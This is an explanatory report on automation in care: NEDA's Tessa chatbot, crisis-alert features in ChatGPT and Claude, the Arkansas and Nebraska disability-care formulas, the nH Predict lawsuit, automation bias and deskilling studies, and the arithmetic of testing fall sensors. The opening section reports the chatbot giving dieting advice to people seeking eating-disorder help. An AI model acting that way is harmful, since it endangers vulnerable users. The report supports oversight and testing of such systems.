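The Wall Street Journal reports that news of the closure drew many people to NEDA's website to test the chatbot, and that some of them received the dieting advice. A simple automatic check could have found the problem months earlier. A scripted chatbot has a list of approved replies, so software can compare every message the chatbot sends with the list and raise an alarm at the first one that isn't on it. NEDA would have needed access to the messages, or a supplier willing to run the check. A generative chatbot has no such list, so its operator has to keep testing it with difficult questions and reading samples of its answers.

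### Neither helpline nor chatbot

The helpline had already stopped taking new calls and messages when the dieting advice became public, as Wells (2023) reported on 24 May.

| Date | Helpline | Tessa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | Open | Goes on NEDA's website |
| Later in 2022 | Open | Cass adds generated answers |
| 31 March 2023 | Staff learn that it will close | Available |
| By 24 May | Takes no new calls or messages | Available |
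| 30 May | Takes no new calls or messages | NEDA announces its withdrawal |
| 1 June | Closes | Unavailable |

NEDA switched Tessa off within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Restoring the helpline would have been harder, because NEDA would have had to keep or rehire the people who trained the volunteers and handled emergencies, and their jobs were ending that week. NEDA had offered the volunteers other roles, including testing Tessa. *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (Harper, 2023) reproduces a statement of 2 June in which the union said it was appalled that NEDA had closed the helpline without "some kind of tested support in place".

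People could still use NEDA's online screening tool and treatment directory, or ring 988 in a crisis. NEDA has not reopened the helpline. Its *Get Help* page directs callers to other charities, one of which answers the telephone for 60 hours a week and another for 50, compared with 46 for NEDA's own line, going by the hours in its closing notice. Longer hours do not mean that the other charities had enough staff for another 1,350 people a week, the average number who had used NEDA's helpline.

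Faith Fischetti, a volunteer who had tried Tessa and got irrelevant links, asked why NEDA couldn't have both a chatbot to screen people around the clock and a human helpline behind it. Keeping both would have cost more than closing the helpline. But if NEDA had run both for even a few months, with staff reading what Tessa sent, it would have had a chance to discover the generated answers while it still had people to take over.

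### From chatbot to human

General chatbots now have ways to direct a person in crisis to human help. They differ mainly in whether anyone else learns of the danger if the person does nothing.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets adults name one other adult for ChatGPT to alert. The contact must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring detects signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team reviews the case. If the reviewers are concerned, the contact gets a short email, text or app message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. The feature works only on personal accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

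For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, the parent takes the place of the chosen contact. OpenAI has reviewers look at each flagged case. If there are signs of acute distress, it alerts parents by email, text and push notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* states that parents cannot read the conversations.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a small AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the model finds them, a banner shows helplines from a directory that the company ThroughLine maintains. Anthropic's help page also includes a short safety plan that users can make for themselves. Google's Gemini also directs people to a hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

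| Arrangement | Trigger | Does a person review it? | Who learns of the danger | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, Trusted Contact | Automated monitoring | Yes, before every notice | One adult the user chose | OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour |
| ChatGPT, linked teenager | Automated monitoring | Yes | Parents, unless they opted out | After the review |
| Claude, crisis banner | Automated scan | No, the banner is automatic | A helpline, if the user contacts it | When the user gets in touch |

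A banner appears almost immediately, but a user who ignores it may never speak to anyone, so there is no limit on how long a problem can go undetected. Personal alarms have the same weakness, since many people who fall never press the button.

Trusted Contact can shorten the delay, but the delay can still be much longer than an hour. Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT at one in the morning and the reviewers finish by two. His sister, whom he named as his contact, reads the text message when she wakes at seven, six hours after he wrote. Users can name only one person, and OpenAI describes no further step if that person misses the message. Someone who has nobody to name gets only the helpline details.

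There is little independent evidence on how well any of this works. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families, found that Claude offers crisis resources when users clearly signal self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but often misjudges whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. The group advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health was erratic in the January 2026 tests.

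### Telling someone without consent

The case for contacting someone without consent is that a suicidal person may be unable or unwilling to ask for help, and a provider who sees the danger but shows only a telephone number leaves the decision to that person. Services staffed by people don't always wait for consent, and NEDA cited its duty to report as a reason for closing the helpline.

One objection is that most alerts would be false. Suppose a provider scans a million conversations a week and 100 of them involve someone in immediate danger. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others raises about 5,090 flags, of which about 1 in 57 is real. That is accurate enough for showing a banner, which does little harm when it is wrong, and Anthropic's scan accordingly flags even fictional scenarios about suicide. Messaging relatives would require a more accurate detector,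 because this one would send them about 5,000 false alarms a week.

Human review helps a lot. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the false flags and pass on 90% of the real ones, 81 notices are about people in danger and 250 are not, so about one in four is real. At five minutes per flag, the review takes about 11 full-time staff. Reviewers also dismiss the flags of nine people who are in danger, so no notice is sent about them. OpenAI would rather send parents some false alarms than stay silent, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025).

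Privacy is the harder objection, because employees in the example review about 5,000 conversations a week in which nobody is in immediate danger, and they notify nobody about most of them. When they do notify someone, it may be the wrong person. An 11-year-old girl told NEDA's helpline that her parents did not believe in eating disorders and had told her just to eat more. Another, in Greece, was terrified of telling her parents. Staff also heard from more children who were being abused or neglected at home. A volunteer could find out that a parent was part of the problem before deciding what to do, whereas an automatic rule would alert the parent anyway. Leaving the chat out of the alert gives the child some protection, but the parent still learns that something is wrong.

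For adults, Trusted Contact avoids much of this by asking for consent beforehand, when the user is presumably calmer and can choose someone safe. It is the best current arrangement for those who sign up, though they can remove the contact during a crisis.

That leaves adults who have named nobody and seem about to kill themselves. Only the emergency services could reach most of them in time. At the launch of its parental controls, OpenAI was still working out when to involve the police in a direct threat to life, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. A needless police visit is frightening and sometimes worse, but if a trained reviewer believes that someone is about to die, sending help seems right even without consent. The strongest reason to keep such visits rare is that people who expect one may stop telling the chatbot how they feel, leaving the software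 and the reviewers nothing to act on.

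## Formulas that set how many hours of care a person gets

A wrong score on a home-care assessment can leave a disabled person short of help for a year, whereas a needless police visit is over in an hour or two. In January 2016 the US state of Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled people got and began using a formula instead. The formula applied to ARChoices, a programme within Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. ARChoices pays for carers who help with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, so that people can stay out of nursing homes.

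### From questionnaire to hours

Before 2013, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services visited each person at home, asked about 30 questions and decided the hours. That year the department introduced ArPath, a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still set the hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for claimants by the free legal service that fought the cuts, describes what changed in 2016. From then on, the process had four steps:

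1. A nurse visits and scores the person. For everyday tasks such as eating or turning over in bed, the scale runs from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Other questions cover diagnoses, treatments and symptoms such as fever or weight loss.
2. Software applies 16 pages of sorting rules, called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), to the answers.
3. The rules place the person in one of 23 groups.
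4. The person gets the weekly hours that the department has attached to that group.

Steps 2 and 3 rank people by need, while step 4 depends on a separate decision about how much care people at each level should get. The department made that decision itself and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind it. One group was allotted 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. The highest group in use seems to have been one with 46 hours, which had 158 people that November, about 2% of the programme. If so, anyone who had been getting 56 hours, the old maximum for disabled adults under 65, lost at least ten hours a week, even if the nurse and the software made no mistakes.

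### One point for eating

These invented rules, much simpler than the real ones, show how much can depend on one answer. The software adds up the scores for four tasks: moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, cleaning up after using it, and eating. It also checks whether the person has a listed condition, such as cerebral palsy or an open pressure sore.

| Invented rules | Total under 12 | Total of 12 or more |
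| --- | --- | --- |
| No listed condition | 16 hours a week | 30 hours a week |
| Listed condition | 24 hours a week | 44 hours a week |

A woman with cerebral palsy who scores 3 ("limited assistance") on every task has a total of 12 and gets 44 hours of care a week. If the nurse scores her 2 ("supervision") for eating, perhaps because she managed lunch well that day, her total is 11 and she gets 24 hours. That one-point difference cuts her care by 20 hours a week, or 1,040 hours over a year. If the nurse scores her correctly but the software fails to count her cerebral palsy, she gets 30 hours a week. If both errors occur, she gets 16.

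The real rules had jumps like this too. A single point, such as one for a fever in the last three days, could make a huge difference, according to a Guardian article quoted on Slashdot. A fever is usually gone within a week, so it is an odd reason to give someone more home care for a year. Any system that sorts people into groups has such jumps, but a formula that added a couple of hours for each point would avoid them. A nurse deciding for herself could also be badly wrong, but she would be unlikely to halve someone's care because of one point for eating.

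### Cerebral palsy and diabetes

The department reviewed the programme in May 2016 and found that 47% of the people in it, roughly 4,000, had lost hours. It did not report how many hours they lost. About 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year or so. Most of them had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. People with large losses are more likely to look for a lawyer, so the average cut across the programme was probably smaller.

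Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, sued the department in federal court. The department had reduced both people's approved hours, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. Ledgerwood's fell from 56 hours a week to 32, according to Hope K's blog post *The People vs Artificial Intelligence*. This 43% cut matches the average that Ledgerwood and others alleged in a later state court case.

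Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reported that the software supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The claimants' side discovered this only through a lawsuit. Hope K writes that the cerebral palsy error lasted nearly two years. There had been a warning at a federal trial in 2016, when the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client.

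The errors were hard to notice because a letter with the wrong number of hours looks just like one with the right number. Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge, testified that he did not understand the formula, and neither he nor his senior staff knew of anyone in the department who could explain it. The department also kept no regular count of whose hours had gone down. But someone could have found this kind of error without understanding all 16 pages, by entering an imaginary client with and without cerebral palsy in a case where the rules say that the diagnosis changes the group. Getting the same hours for both versions would have shown that the software was wrong.

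### What the Arkansas courts decided

In November 2016, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the federal court ruled that the department had not given Jacobs proper notice, and issued a permanent injunction. It rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. The courts did not rule that the formula gave people too little care.

Seven people sued in state court in January 2017, and the judge temporarily barred the department from reducing their hours. The state's supreme court upheld this order later that year. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court agreed that the claimants faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, and held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals process before suing.

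In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen banned the formula throughout the state until the department adopted it properly. He found that the department had given the public inadequate notice of the rule (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula*, 2018). That same week, state legislators approved an emergency rule allowing the formula. The department was then found in contempt of court, but the supreme court overturned that order in 2019. By then the department had moved to another assessment tool.

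The lawsuits were useful mainly because they made officials testify about a formula they could not explain and let outside experts check what the software did. An ordinary hearing about one person's hours would probably not have required that testimony or allowed that check.

### A nurse with no say

The nurse who filled in the questionnaire had seen the person's home and watched them try to stand up, so she was well placed to notice an absurd result. But after January 2016 the formula set the hours, and she no longer had the authority to act that a human fallback needs. She also did not know how the formula worked, so she could not tell which answer had reduced someone's care by 20 hours. She could have changed answers until the number looked right, but only by recording things that were not true.

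Arkansas had reasons to stop relying on nurses' judgement to set hours. Two nurses may give the same person different hours, and a family that argues well may get more. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. When Legal Aid suggested going back to nurses' judgement, a federal official replied that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

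The formula guarantees that the same answers lead to the same hours, but a nurse still supplies the answers. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, said the department needed to administer ArPath more consistently, and his organisation warns in its guide that nurses sometimes rush or record people as more capable than they are. Because hours jump from one group to the next, two nurses whose scores differ by one point could produce a bigger difference in hours than if each had used her own judgement. The department could have tested this by having two nurses separately assess the same 100 people, then comparing how much their hours differed under each method.

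States also had a financial reason to use a formula. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, explains that they need to contain costs and share out limited resources as more people need care. If there is too little care for everyone, somebody has to ration it. A table of hours makes the total cost predictable and spares the nurse from refusing people in person. The formula did not cut everyone's care. Ginger Elder, who later sued over a different tool, got more hours in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

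Cuts can also fail to save money. The department estimated that Medicaid spent an average of $18,170 a year on someone in ARChoices, compared with $50,100 on someone in an institution. Of the $18,170, $8,504 went on the programme's own services. Cutting those services by 43% would save about $3,660 per person a year. If about one in ten of the people affected moved into a nursing home as a result, the extra cost would cancel out the savings.

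The federal objection was to nurses allocating hours at their discretion. That objection may not have prevented a nurse from reporting an implausible result to someone who could check the software, and the formula would still have been used to set hours in ordinary cases.

### Budgets in Idaho, tiers in Nebraska

Idaho's formula sets a yearly budget for adults with developmental disabilities. Outside assessors supply the answers and the state's software calculates the limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2012). In the class action K.W. v. Armstrong, the claimants alleged that the state had made cuts of up to 42% and kept its method secret. In 2014 the court halted cuts dating from 2011, which restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014)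 by ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represents the claimants. In 2016 the court went further than the Arkansas courts and held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports. A settlement that year required a new system, but the ACLU says Idaho has yet to introduce a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

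Nebraska began using an assessment tool called interRAI in 2025. The state says 717 more people have since been able to get services and administrative costs have fallen, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. People who had waited years on the state's long list have good reason to welcome that. But nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities have lost funding, as KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reported in September. Ohio and Indiana are also introducing the tool.

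One of them is Doug Straub, who is 45, cannot speak, eats through a tube and needs someone to suction his airway so he can breathe. The tool moved him from the "high" tier of need to "intermediate", which cut the funding for his day programme by about half. He used to have an aide to himself there and now shares one with two other people. When the group went bowling one Monday, he sat and watched. Reyes (2026) reports in *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* that a contractor was reviewing the tool by August 2026.

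### nH Predict

Private insurers make a similar decision when a patient leaves hospital and needs rehabilitation. Many older Americans get Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, through private Medicare Advantage plans, which decide how long they will pay for a rehabilitation stay. The insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth have a tool for this, nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need.

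In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict to make decisions against patients, in breach of their insurance terms. UnitedHealth has said publicly that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. Raw Story reports that health insurers generally insist that people ultimately review these decisions, but that some scholars doubt this routinely happens.

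Both accounts could be partly right, because a doctor may sign every decision and still almost never depart from the predicted date. A reporter who investigated the tool told Marketplace that Medicare has said insurers must involve a human in such decisions rather than leave them to their own algorithm. Without the insurer's records, it is hard to tell whether a doctor reviewed the case or only signed the decision. Those records could settle much of the disagreement if they showed how often reviewers approved care beyond the predicted date and how long they spent on each file.

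The judge in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth threw out several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them but let the breach of contract claims continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, as Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reported. In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

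In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for adding it had passed more than a year earlier. After nearly three years, the central claims about nH Predict were still allegations.

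### Ten days to appeal

Both the states and the insurers allow appeals, but the person who has lost care has to start one. In Arkansas, people had 30 days to appeal, but had to do so within 10 days to keep their old hours until the hearing. If they then lost, they owed the department for the extra care, a frightening prospect for someone poor enough to qualify for Medicaid.

Many of those affected are too ill to appeal, and Jacobs could sue only through her son. About 100 people went to Legal Aid, roughly 1 in 40 of those who had lost hours. Others may have appealed without a lawyer, but someone who lives alone with dementia is unlikely to have done so.

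People also have to know why they lost care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state's notice left a participant "unable to effectively challenge the reduction". Even a clear notice would not have helped much with the coding errors in Arkansas. At a hearing, someone could show that the nurse had recorded a wrong answer, but could not show that the software had ignored a correct one. Each person with cerebral palsy saw only their own letter and could not tell from it that hundreds of other people had the same problem.

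Finally, they have to be able to wait. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a federal court decision in Arkansas, describes what three people said in their complaint had happened to them under the tool that replaced RUGs in 2019. All three appealed promptly. The last column is a rough estimate from the dates and hours they gave.

| Claimant | Care before | Care after | Period | Hours lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
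| Ginger Elder | About 30 hours a week | None | 25 March to 26 May 2019 | 270 |
| Jacqueline Dearmore | 143 hours a month | 103 hours a month | 1 December 2019 to 3 March 2020 | 120 |
| Benjamin Taylor | 137 hours a month | 86.75 hours a month | 1 March to 20 May 2020 | 130 |

The claimants alleged that the department's computers reduced or ended care by the tenth day after a notice unless staff stopped the change. They said stopping it required several units to enter information by hand, which took at least three working days, and that nobody checked that every unit had done so. If one unit forgot, they said, the cut went ahead. Elder's care resumed three days after she sued, and Dearmore's resumed after the department received her lawsuit. The court let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The department settled in 2023 for $460,000 and agreed to change its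 procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

In Nebraska, 238 families had appealed by the end of January 2026, and the state had not reversed a single decision. If the state had ruled on all of these appeals, and each had a 1 in 50 chance of deserving to succeed, there would be less than a 1% chance that a process that caught every mistake would reverse no decisions. The lack of reversals is poor evidence that the tool is right, because the department that made the decisions also rules on the appeals. However, some appeals may still have been pending, and the tool may be more accurate than the families believe.

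A lawsuit takes even longer. When the parties to the nH Predict case filed their *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that September, three of the eight plaintiffs were estates of people who had died. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) lists estate representatives in place of two more, Carol Clemens and William Hull. These deaths are not evidence that UnitedHealth's decisions harmed the patients, since people who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay are often old and very ill. But even if the plaintiffs win, at least five of the eight patients can no longer use the care they say they were owed.

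## Keeping people able to take over

When a sensor stops working at night, only the people on shift can respond in time. They need to know that it has stopped, and to have the time to respond, the skill to do the system's work by hand and the authority to act on what they see. There must also be enough of them, because one fault can leave a whole building unprotected.

In Espoo the alarms reached nobody, so the night staff did not know they were needed. The nurses in Arkansas could see that a disabled person needed more help but had no authority to change the hours of care. A lack of skill is harder to spot than either of these problems, because nobody needs the skill while the system is working.

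### What automation leaves to people

The standard account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers industrial plants run from control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

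Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of watching an automated process. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

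An operator also needs to know what has happened in the last few hours. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Similarly, a carer who walked the corridor at midnight knows who was restless and who had a cough. If she has instead spent the night in front of a screen that showed no alerts, and the system fails at 3 a.m., she has to find this out while checking everyone.

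Bainbridge cited laboratory research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

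Automation complacency means a carer doesn't look for problems she could recognise, whereas loss of skill means she doesn't recognise them even when she looks. More frequent checks would help with complacency but do much less for loss of skill.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and recommended alarms on the alarms where necessary. Link supervision provides this. She suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. Nobody can rehearse a fault they have never thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

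Her paper is an argument supported by studies of other kinds of work, and care differs in important ways from running a chemical plant. Night staff still wash people, turn them in bed and talk to them, so they keep practising most of their skills. They could lose a narrower set, mainly knowing how each resident usually sleeps and noticing small changes from the doorway. But staff turnover can remove that knowledge faster than forgetting does. If a home stops its rounds and replaces half of its night staff over the next two years, half of the team may never have made a round there.

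### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss from medical AI comes from bowel examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on colonoscopy video. They examined how well doctors did without the software after they had got used to it.

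The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It compared the rates for examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
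| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If the fall was due entirely to the doctors, they were finding adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before.

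The last row of the table is a reason for doubt. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Even if the software helped less than hoped, it is hard to see why it would make the search worse, so something else had probably changed. One possibility is workload, since the centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and doctors in a hurry find less. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. About half of the six-point fall also appears in the examinations with AI, and loss of skill is a poor explanation for that half.

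Three months is also very little time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. A change in attention seems more likely, since doctors who were used to seeing a box around each growth may have searched less actively without one. That would be closer to complacency, and presumably easier to reverse. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then tested all of them without it, would be much more convincing.

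The result still matters for care homes, because a night check is also a visual search for something that usually isn't there. But a colonoscopy is a far more demanding search than a look at a bed, and an experienced carer is unlikely to forget what a person on the floor looks like. If carers do lose a skill, it is more likely to be the ability to notice that a resident in bed is unwell. A home could test this by switching its sensors off for a few planned nights a year, with extra staff, and recording what the carers notice.

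### When the advice is wrong

A person can also fail to take over while the system is still running, by accepting a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors in the study had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive sound advice throughout, and planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases for the rest.

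The doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The advice differed in only three of the six cases, so the loss in those three was probably about 28 points.

Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the difference between the groups combines the help that one got from right answers with the harm that the other got from wrong ones. Without a group that worked alone, the trial can't show whether doctors do worse with faulty advice than with none. The faulty advice also had errors in half of the cases, far more than a useful product would make, and the paper was a preprint that no journal had yet reviewed. Still, 20 hours of training did not stop doctors from being misled, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on a training course.

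In a study closer to care work, Morey and colleagues asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which of ten hospital patients were heading for an emergency (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Participants saw real patients' records, with or without help from three AI tools. With each tool, they did better when its predictions were most accurate and worse when they were most misleading. Most participants were students, and they worked from records, without the other evidence a nurse has at the bedside. A remote worker watching a bank of monitors also lacks that evidence.

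In both experiments, people saw an explicit answer that they could doubt. A fall detector that misses a fall shows no alert, so staff would have to suspect a failure without being given anything to question. The experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to notice a failure in a care home at night, though they can't show by how much.

The US Institute for Healthcare Improvement considers depending on clinicians alone to double-check AI results "an unreliable safety strategy", according to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, an article about a survey of nurses. These two experiments support that view. A provider that wants to know how often its system fails will have to measure it.

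### Why one home can't prove that its sensor is safe

Suppose a home records every emergency for a while and the system misses none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n emergencies without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with such a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly p = 3 / n. After 300 emergencies without a miss, the home can be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than about 1 in 100.

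The invented home with 50 residents averages 0.1 falls a night, so it would take 3,000 nights, or about eight years, to have 300 falls. A hundred such homes would together have 300 falls in a month.

| Falls, none missed | Miss rate could still be | One home needs | 100 homes need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 100 nights | 1 night |
| 30 | 10% | 10 months | 3 nights |
| 100 | 3% | 2.7 years | 10 nights |
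| 300 | 1% | 8 years | 30 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 82 years | 10 months |

A manager who tries a sensor for ten months, sees it catch all 30 falls and cancels the rounds may still have bought one that misses 1 fall in 10. Local trials can measure a sensor's false alarm rate much faster than its rate of missed falls. At ten false alarms a night, a home will have counted about 70 after a week, which is enough for a fair estimate of how much needless work the sensor will cause.

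Eight years is also far longer than any version of the software will last. An update can raise or lower the miss rate, so the count has to start again after each one. It also has to start again when the residents change, because a detector that works well for people who fall heavily may do badly with people who slide off the edge of the bed.

The whole calculation also assumes that the home knows about all 300 falls, including any that raised no alert.

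### Finding the misses sooner

Pooling records from many homes provides enough falls to estimate the miss rate without waiting years for one home to record them. Every home has to count falls in the same way and record how somebody discovered each one, how long the person had been on the floor and which version of the software was running. The pooled rate is a good guide to how the product performs overall but only a rough guide to any particular room, because even a 1% miss rate can include a home where wardrobes block the sensors in six bedrooms.

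Before a system goes live, a home can run it silently, with its alerts recorded but hidden from staff, while the usual rounds continue. Afterwards somebody compares the alerts with the falls that staff found. The Nobi lamps in north-west England started in a similar mode. If no carer enters the room within, say, ten minutes of an alert, the home can release it to staff so that the resident isn't left on the floor. The home still learns which falls the system detected, but no longer learns how long staff would have taken without it. One home would see about nine falls in three months of silent running, so it would take about 34 homes to reach 300 falls.

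Staged emergencies test what happens after detection. A volunteer lies on the floor of an empty bedroom, and a colleague times how long it takes someone to reach her. Acted falls are weak evidence of how well the detector works, but the exercise also tests the telephone, the login, the battery, the door and whether anyone comes. Problems with these caused several of the worst failures in care homes. One staged fall on any night in the year before March 2025 would have shown that the alarms in Espoo were reaching nobody.

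The same arithmetic applies to drills. If a home stages a fall every week for a year and help reaches the volunteer in time all 52 times, it can be confident that the response fails less than about 6% of the time. That is weak proof, but most broken links fail every time, so the first drill finds them. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Staging a fall avoids this problem, since the system has worked if the alert arrives.

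Once the rounds have stopped, random human checks are the only one of these methods that can reveal misses in normal use. Suppose the sensor in the invented home misses 1 fall in 10, and a resident whose fall it misses lies on the floor until morning. Each night, software picks ten rooms and times at random, and a carer looks in. Each resident gets a visit on one night in five, and the visit comes after the fall only about half the time, so the checks find about one in ten of the missed falls.

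The home has one missed fall every 100 nights, so its own checks will find one about every 1,000 nights. Checks across 100 homes will find about 36 a year. Multiplying by ten gives about 360 missed falls out of roughly 3,650 falls, a miss rate of about 10%. Chance alone could put the estimate between 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to tell a good detector from a bad one. Like the old rounds, the checks would not find anyone who had got back into bed by herself.

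At five minutes each, ten checks take 50 minutes of staff time a night, compared with almost 21 hours for five full rounds. Ten checks find too few of the people who need help to replace rounds as protection. But they give every night worker a reason to keep paying attention and some regular practice in looking at sleeping residents, much like the short period of hands-on control that Bainbridge proposed for each shift. Software chooses the rooms because staff who choose for themselves will tend to pick the ones near the office.

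### Two carers and fifty bedrooms

Suppose the server that runs the sensors fails at one in the morning and the home wants its old rounds back. If N residents each need a check that takes t minutes, and each of them is due one every T minutes, the number of carers who must do nothing else is

N × t / T.

For 50 residents, five minutes per check and a round every 120 minutes, this comes to 2.1 carers. A check took about five minutes, including walking there and recording it, in the six Quantum Care homes before they introduced acoustic monitoring.

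The invented home has cut its night team to two people since it bought the sensors. They spend most of their time turning residents, taking them to the toilet and giving medication, which leaves each of them 24 minutes an hour to spare. Together, that equals 0.8 of a carer. The home is 1.3 carers short, so it has to find two more people.

If the failed server belongs to the supplier and covers 40 such homes, each home needs two more people at the same time. The total depends heavily on how long a check takes.

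| Time per check | Carers needed for rounds | Extra people, one home | Extra people, 40 homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 1.3 | 1 | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 | 2 | 80 |

One home can probably get somebody within an hour or two by ringing an agency or a day worker who lives nearby, but forty homes ringing the same agencies at one in the morning won't find 80 people. Each home's contingency plan can be sensible and still depend on staff the other 39 homes are also counting on. Calling in day staff helps that night but leaves the home short in the morning.

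Without extra people, the two carers need more than five hours to fit one round of full checks on all 50 residents around their other work. With a one-minute look through each door, they could get round everyone in about an hour and find anyone on the floor. They could then concentrate on the residents most likely to fall. They have time for 19 full checks in a two-hour period. Someone has to choose those 19 residents beforehand and keep the list on paper, since the outage may also take down the electronic records.

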